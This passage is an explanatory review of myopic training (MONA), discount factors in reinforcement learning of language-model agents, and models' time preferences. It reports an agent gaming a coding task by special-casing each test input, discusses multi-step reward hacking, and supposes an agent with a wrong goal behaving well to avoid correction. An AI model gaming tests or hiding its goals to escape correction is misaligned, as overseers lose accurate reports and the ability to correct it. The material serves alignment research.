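MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The experimenters discouraged this with the penalty on long code. The penalty for ten special cases of 50 characters each is a full point, as much as the agent earns by passing every test.

Whether a hack takes one step or several depends on what the designer counts as a step. Lindner gives the example of a research agent that works for an hour before an overseer judges its approach, instead of for a day before the overseer judges the result. Any hack that the agent can complete within the hour is then a single-step hack. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For a very capable agent, that step could be short, and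 the overseer has to make more judgements when steps are shorter.

Step-by-step scores can also go wrong without deception. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that learned video editing from the final result plus a judge's score for each turn. After the 30th training update, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often delivered nothing. In the end, 44.1% of runs hit their limit, compared with 0.3% for agents trained on the final result alone.

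These agents also learned from the final result, so this wasn't MONA, but a one-step agent could get stuck in the same way. If the judge scores one more search above finishing at every turn, the agent never finishes. To fix this, the researchers phased out the judge's scores between updates 20 and 30, then trained on the result alone. This gave an average score of 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 without a judge. A designer using MONA can't use this fix, because it reintroduces the outcome optimisation that MONA is designed to avoid.

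### Good strategies that nobody foresees

Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would probably not have learned it.

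Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Commentators found the move strange but took it seriously once they saw it, so a top player might have approved of it. People can often recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner says the same of research proposals, and expects that MONA could produce agents well above human level in some fields, though below what ordinary training could reach with a correct reward.

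Filan suggests measuring how much performance is lost to short-sighted training by training a Go program on the value estimates of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. The MONA experiments can't show how large this loss is, because the experimenters built each environment so that the highest reward came from a hack, which meant that giving up reward improved the result. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

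A longer optimisation horizon doesn't always recover the lost reward either. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the upper path and receives a total of 91. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. A three-step agent takes the upper path again. The one-step agent does well only by luck, and it could just as easily prepare for a hack if the preparation brought a high immediate reward. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack.

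### How myopic training could produce a far-sighted agent

A short-sighted training objective doesn't ensure a short-sighted policy. Language models learn to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also already have its own goals when it starts the task, and pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

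*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An *episode* is one complete training run of the task. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press the button. This is a looser kind of myopia than MONA's, because the agent may plan freely within an episode.

The agent might still refrain from pressing the button if it reasons that its predecessor thinks as it does. Pressing would then suggest that the predecessor also pressed, which would leave the agent with 1 − 10 = −9 points instead of 0. Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. In both cases, the agent cares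 only about its present reward but acts as if it cared about later episodes.

Training discourages some of this reasoning, though this pressure stops when training ends. The predecessor has already acted, so in any given episode pressing always earns one more point than refraining, and an algorithm that credits only the present episode reinforces pressing. Such an algorithm also discourages any deal with a later self that lowers present reward.

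*Non-myopia stories* collects six routes by which an AI system might come to care about what happens after its training episode:

| Route | How it would work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | A model that imitates a far-sighted person takes on that person's long-term plans | Argument |
| Simpler goals | "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until midnight", so training may favour it | Argument |
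| Meta-learning | An outer process copies the agents that do best over many episodes | Experiment |
| Trade | The agent helps others later in return for reward now, or because it expects its earlier selves to have done the same | Argument |
| Forecasts in the reward | The agent learns to predict what the overseer expects, and plans for it | Argument |
| Protecting a goal | An agent with the wrong goal earns more in training if it cares about the future and behaves well to avoid correction | Argument |

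Krueger and colleagues ran the experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* and found that adding an outer loop of meta-learning sometimes made learners act for the benefit of later episodes. A Q-learning agent occasionally did so without an outer loop, by cooperating with its past self in a game much like the button.

The button example shows why an outer loop matters. Within each episode, training favours pressing by one point. Over 50 episodes, however, an agent that always presses earns 50 points and loses 490, totalling −440, while one that never presses gets 0. If the outer loop compares these totals and copies the better agent, agents that never press become more common, even though no single episode rewarded them for not pressing.

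Ordinary development can include a weak outer loop of this kind, because engineers try several settings and keep the version that scores best. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether this selects strongly enough to matter. In MONA's coding experiment, the hacking agents had the higher measured reward, so a developer who trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would be selecting for the behaviour that the one-step training was meant to prevent. Choosing agents by approval, or by separate tests that they can't influence, would avoid this.

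## Discounting in the training of language-model agents

MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards, whereas most reinforcement learning on language models gives every action full credit for a reward at the end of the run. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The few experiments with other values had mixed results. Some made models quicker with little or no loss of accuracy, but in another, a γ of 0.95 lowered the largest model's accuracy by more than 13 percentage points.

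### What counts as a step

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The designer can treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token to it. For an agent that uses tools, the designer can instead treat a whole turn (everything the model writes before the tool or the user replies) as one action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a collection of training environments, also describes treating the entire interaction as a single action.

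The choice between discounting per turn and per token matters because runs contain far more tokens than turns. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a single answer at about 500 tokens for an easy maths problem and over 30,000 for a hard competition problem, and an agent's task at 10 to more than 100 turns. With a γ of 0.95, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.38 on turn 20 if discounted per turn, but less than a hundred-billionth after 500 tokens if discounted per token. If each turn has 500 tokens, 0.95 per turn corresponds to about 0.9999 per token.

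Developers have good reasons to set γ to 1. Every run has a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting. If the only reward is 1 for a correct result, the expected undiscounted return equals the success rate, which developers usually report.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the most popular training method, also has no natural place for a discount. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token in an above-average attempt more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely. Because all the tokens in an attempt share one score, GRPO in effect treats the attempt as a single step.

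Liu and colleagues consider this a drawback because it removes the incentive to finish quickly. But a designer can restore that incentive by multiplying the final reward by γ once for each token or turn used, then running GRPO as usual.

### The price of an extra step

An attempt that succeeds on turn T has a discounted return of γ^(T−1) from the start, and a failed attempt has a return of 0. Suppose an agent can work quickly, succeeding 60% of the time in 10 turns, or carefully, succeeding 80% of the time in 20 turns.

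| γ per turn | Quick | Careful | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Careful |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 | Careful |
| 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.45 | Quick |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Quick |

The agent switches at a γ of about 0.972. Below that, it gives up a quarter of its successes to save ten turns.

When γ is close to 1, accuracy comes first. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* derives the approximation

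discounted return ≈ p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)],

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, the second part of the bracket shrinks to zero, so the policy with the higher p wins. Length matters only between policies with the same p, where the shorter one wins. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. This implies that some amount of discounting is free, but it doesn't say how much.

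### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

The same paper tested this prediction on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were trained with GRPO to solve maths problems, with a reward of γᴷ for a correct answer, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The table gives accuracy and average response length for some of the tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
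|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (school maths) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy. Phi-4's gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two problems on a 30-problem exam.

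Part of this result follows from how the experimenters chose γ. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest responses. Accuracy on the test problems is better evidence because they did not use it to choose γ. The experiment therefore shows that a designer who tunes γ carefully can shorten reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, but it does not show that discounting is harmless in general. In a separate test on Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

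The experimenters also penalised large changes from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Where it mattered, they adjusted the number of attempts so that the discounted and undiscounted models trained on similar amounts of text. They discounted only the reasoning, not the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting that the grading program needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers.

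### Guessing numbers and writing code

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs 4.9 guesses on average and six at most. In this experiment, they calculated a discounted return for every turn and standardised the returns across the whole training batch, rather than using GRPO.

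Agents trained with lower values of γ took fewer turns. At γ = 0.9, the agent learned binary search. In an example at γ = 0.999, the agent guessed 14, then 22, later repeated a guess, and used all ten trials without finding the number.

A success on the fifth guess is worth 0.66 at γ = 0.9, and one on the tenth is worth only 0.39. At γ = 0.999 both are worth more than 0.99, so the agent has almost no incentive to be quick. But it still has an incentive to find the number before its trials run out, and binary search always does. The discount therefore probably helped the agent learn a strategy that was already optimal without it.

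*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) also favours discounting, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% with no discounting.

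The last two figures may not be comparable. The method also gives failed attempts partial reward when their code resembles that of successful ones. Ding and colleagues' scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a version without this partial reward, whereas their scores for γ = 0.9 match those of the full method. When they added discounting to the version without partial reward, average accuracy fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. The advantage of γ = 0.9 may therefore come from the partial reward.

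### The length tax

The strongest evidence against discounting comes from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests over many turns. For example, the user might ask the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the others. A program then runs a list of checks, such as whether the alarm has the right time, to decide whether the agent succeeded.

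ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each newly passed check. Progress is worth up to 0.5 points in total, and completing the task earns another point. The credit for a turn has two parts. The first compares the whole attempt's undiscounted score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The second is the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average of this sum over all turns on that task.

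Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with γ = 0.95 and γ = 1. They repeated the training with GiGPO, an existing method that compares turns taken at the same stage of progress. Each figure is the share of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
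| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

Removing the discount from ProCredit raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points. The 3-point gain is uncertain because results at γ = 0.95 varied by about that much between runs. The larger gains are more convincing, especially because GiGPO shows the same pattern. At 9B and 35B, discounted ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO, which had completion rates of 72.8% and 75.0%.

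Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a *length tax*. If the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing in the apps, every later reward arrives one turn later, so its value to all the earlier turns is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that value by 5%, whether the agent used the turn to look something up, check its work or do nothing.

In the training data, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16% of groups. With eight attempts per group, chance alone would give about 12%.

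After training, the discounted agents took fewer turns on tasks of every difficulty:

| Model and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
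| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed turns that the harder tasks needed. The 9B model also lost almost 7 points on easy tasks, so the drop wasn't limited to long tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that the discounted agents were partly doing what their objective rewarded. Multiplying each success rate by 0.95 for every turn after the first gives an approximate discounted value. On medium tasks, this value is 0.26 for the 4B model trained at γ = 0.95 and 0.23 for the one trained at γ = 1, so the discounted agent does better on its own objective even though it succeeds less often. On hard tasks at 9B, however, the discounted agent scores 0.03 and the undiscounted one 0.04. Discounting made the 9B agent worse even by the discounted measure, which points to a problem with learning as well as with the objective.

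Another of their experiments supports this. Discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded lowered performance by 4.5 points at 9B and 4.3 at 35B, but did not lower it at 4B. A preference for the shortest success therefore accounts for less than half of the total drop at the two larger sizes. The rest came from groups with failed attempts, where discounting also reduces the credit that early turns receive for later progress.

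### Why the results differ

The experimental results conflict less than they seem to, because the same γ discounts the final reward far more heavily in a long task than in a short one. At γ = 0.9, the first turn is credited with at least 81% of the final reward in Ding and colleagues' three-turn problems and about two-thirds of it in a well-played guessing game. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a 24-turn AppWorld task is credited with only 31%. The effective horizon at that γ is 20 turns, shorter than the average hard task.

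The usefulness of extra turns also depends on the task. In the guessing game, a repeated or badly placed guess adds nothing, so encouraging fewer turns encourages better play. In AppWorld, extra turns are often necessary because the agent has to read a list before it can change the right item. Chains of reasoning probably lie in between, since the model needs some steps and could drop others.

In the reasoning experiments, researchers searched for a γ that left training accuracy intact, whereas Ma and colleagues compared no discounting with 0.95, the default in GiGPO. Their results show that 0.95 is too low for AppWorld but leave open whether a milder discount would help. At γ = 0.995, the first turn of a 24-turn task would still receive 89% of the final reward.

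How each method normalises credit probably also matters. Suppose two attempts both succeed, one in 100 tokens and the other in 200. At γ = 0.9999 per token, their rewards are 0.990 and 0.980. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two it gives these attempts scores as far apart as those of a right and a wrong answer. A tiny discount can therefore have a strong effect on tasks that the model always solves. ProCredit's turn-by-turn credit isn't divided this way, so small differences stay small. But its comparison of whole attempts is never discounted, so when γ is below 1 the two parts of the credit promote different goals.

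Both Liu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues standardise returns over all the tasks in a batch. With γ below 1, an early turn in a long task can then score below average because the task is long. Liu and colleagues found that standardising returns by itself improved learning. But none of these studies compared training with and without standardisation at different values of γ, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement it explains.

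Ma and colleagues cite *GEM* as arguing that γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training. This describes the technical point fairly, but in *GEM* Liu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it. They count the incompatibility against GRPO and recommend a method that allows discounting.

### What a reward for brevity could do to checking

None of these studies measured how often a model checked its work, so the effect of discounting on careful steps is an inference from the mathematics. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and one more turn spent checking would raise this to p′, the check increases the expected discounted reward only if γp′ is greater than p. At γ = 0.95, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs the check to raise its success rate above 84.2%. An agent that already succeeds 96% of the time can't gain from any check, because even certain success one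 turn later is worth only 0.95.

Discounting therefore most discourages checking in agents that are already reliable, and people are most likely to trust those agents with important work. At γ = 0.99, a check can still raise the expected discounted return as long as the success rate is below 99%.

This calculation includes only errors that affect the reward. An agent might also back up a file before deleting it, reread an instruction from much earlier in the conversation or ask the user to confirm a payment. If the final test doesn't check for these precautions, each one reduces the remaining credit by 5% at γ = 0.95 and adds no reward. At γ = 1 they don't change the return, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. The dropped zeros in the reasoning experiment are a small example of a model cutting something it needed because every token reduced its return.

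A moderate discount doesn't protect against multi-step reward hacking either, although it makes the agent less patient. If a hack pays off on turn 20, the first turn still gets 38% of the reward at γ = 0.95, whereas MONA gives it none.

A designer who wants shorter runs could instead penalise only responses above a set length, as in methods Yang and colleagues describe, so that an extra check in a short run is not penalised. Another method strengthens the penalty when responses exceed a target length and relaxes it when they are shorter, much like the adjustable penalty weight in a constrained MDP. The designer could also exempt checks from the discount, as the reasoning experiment exempted final answers. The agent might then learn to do its ordinary work in steps that count as checks, so the exemption would need a reliable way to distinguish checks from ordinary work.

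### Choosing between sooner and later money

Researchers have also asked trained models questions that economists ask people, such as whether they would prefer a smaller payment now or a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people.

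The questionnaire assumes hyperbolic discounting. At the human rate of about κ = 0.013 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now, compared with roughly $88 to $95 at the models' rates. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested whether models apply a time limit sensibly. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts added a deadline of one to five years. Only the six-month option could pay out before the deadline. The study's main model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at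 least 95% of the time.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured patience in models released between May 2024 and November 2025. It also scored how consistent each model's choices were and whether the model could do the same task when given a single clear goal. Newer models generally did better on both scores. The patience results changed little across 36 variants of the prompt.

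Explicit instructions have a larger effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts telling models to focus on the future with prompts telling them to focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when told to focus on the future. They adjusted their choices only partly to the identity and location of the person they were choosing for. Models that handled the instructions correctly tended to choose later payments when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

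Prompts can similarly shift models' attitudes to risk. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that reasoning made models more consistent, but models told to feel mild fear never chose to gamble.

These results are compatible if a capable model answers one kind of question consistently but does not apply a single discount rate to every kind. In that case, a test with a neutral prompt is a poor guide to how the model will choose after a user or developer has told it what to prioritize.

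### Why the answers don't reveal γ

The γ used in training applies per token or turn, while the delays in the questionnaire are in days, so a patient answer is not a sign that the model was trained with a high γ. Writing "$100 in 30 days" takes about as many tokens as writing "$80 today", so even a severe discount per token gives the model almost no reason to prefer the earlier payment. An agent trained at γ = 0.95 per turn could rush through its tasks and still advise a user to save for retirement.

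The measured discount rates don't match the usual training setting of γ = 1 either. If models applied that setting to money, they would always take the larger payment, however late it comes. The models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested did discount later payments, though less than people do. A more likely source of their answers is the vast amount of human writing about interest, inflation and impatience that models learn from before any reinforcement learning.

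A language model's answers can be changed without changing its training reward. Rios-Sialer and colleagues multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4 by adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it ran. This left the model's training history, including whatever γ it used, unchanged.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with different values of γ, then compare their choices about money and the number of turns they take. If only the number of turns changed, the discount would have affected how the model carries out tasks but not what it recommends.
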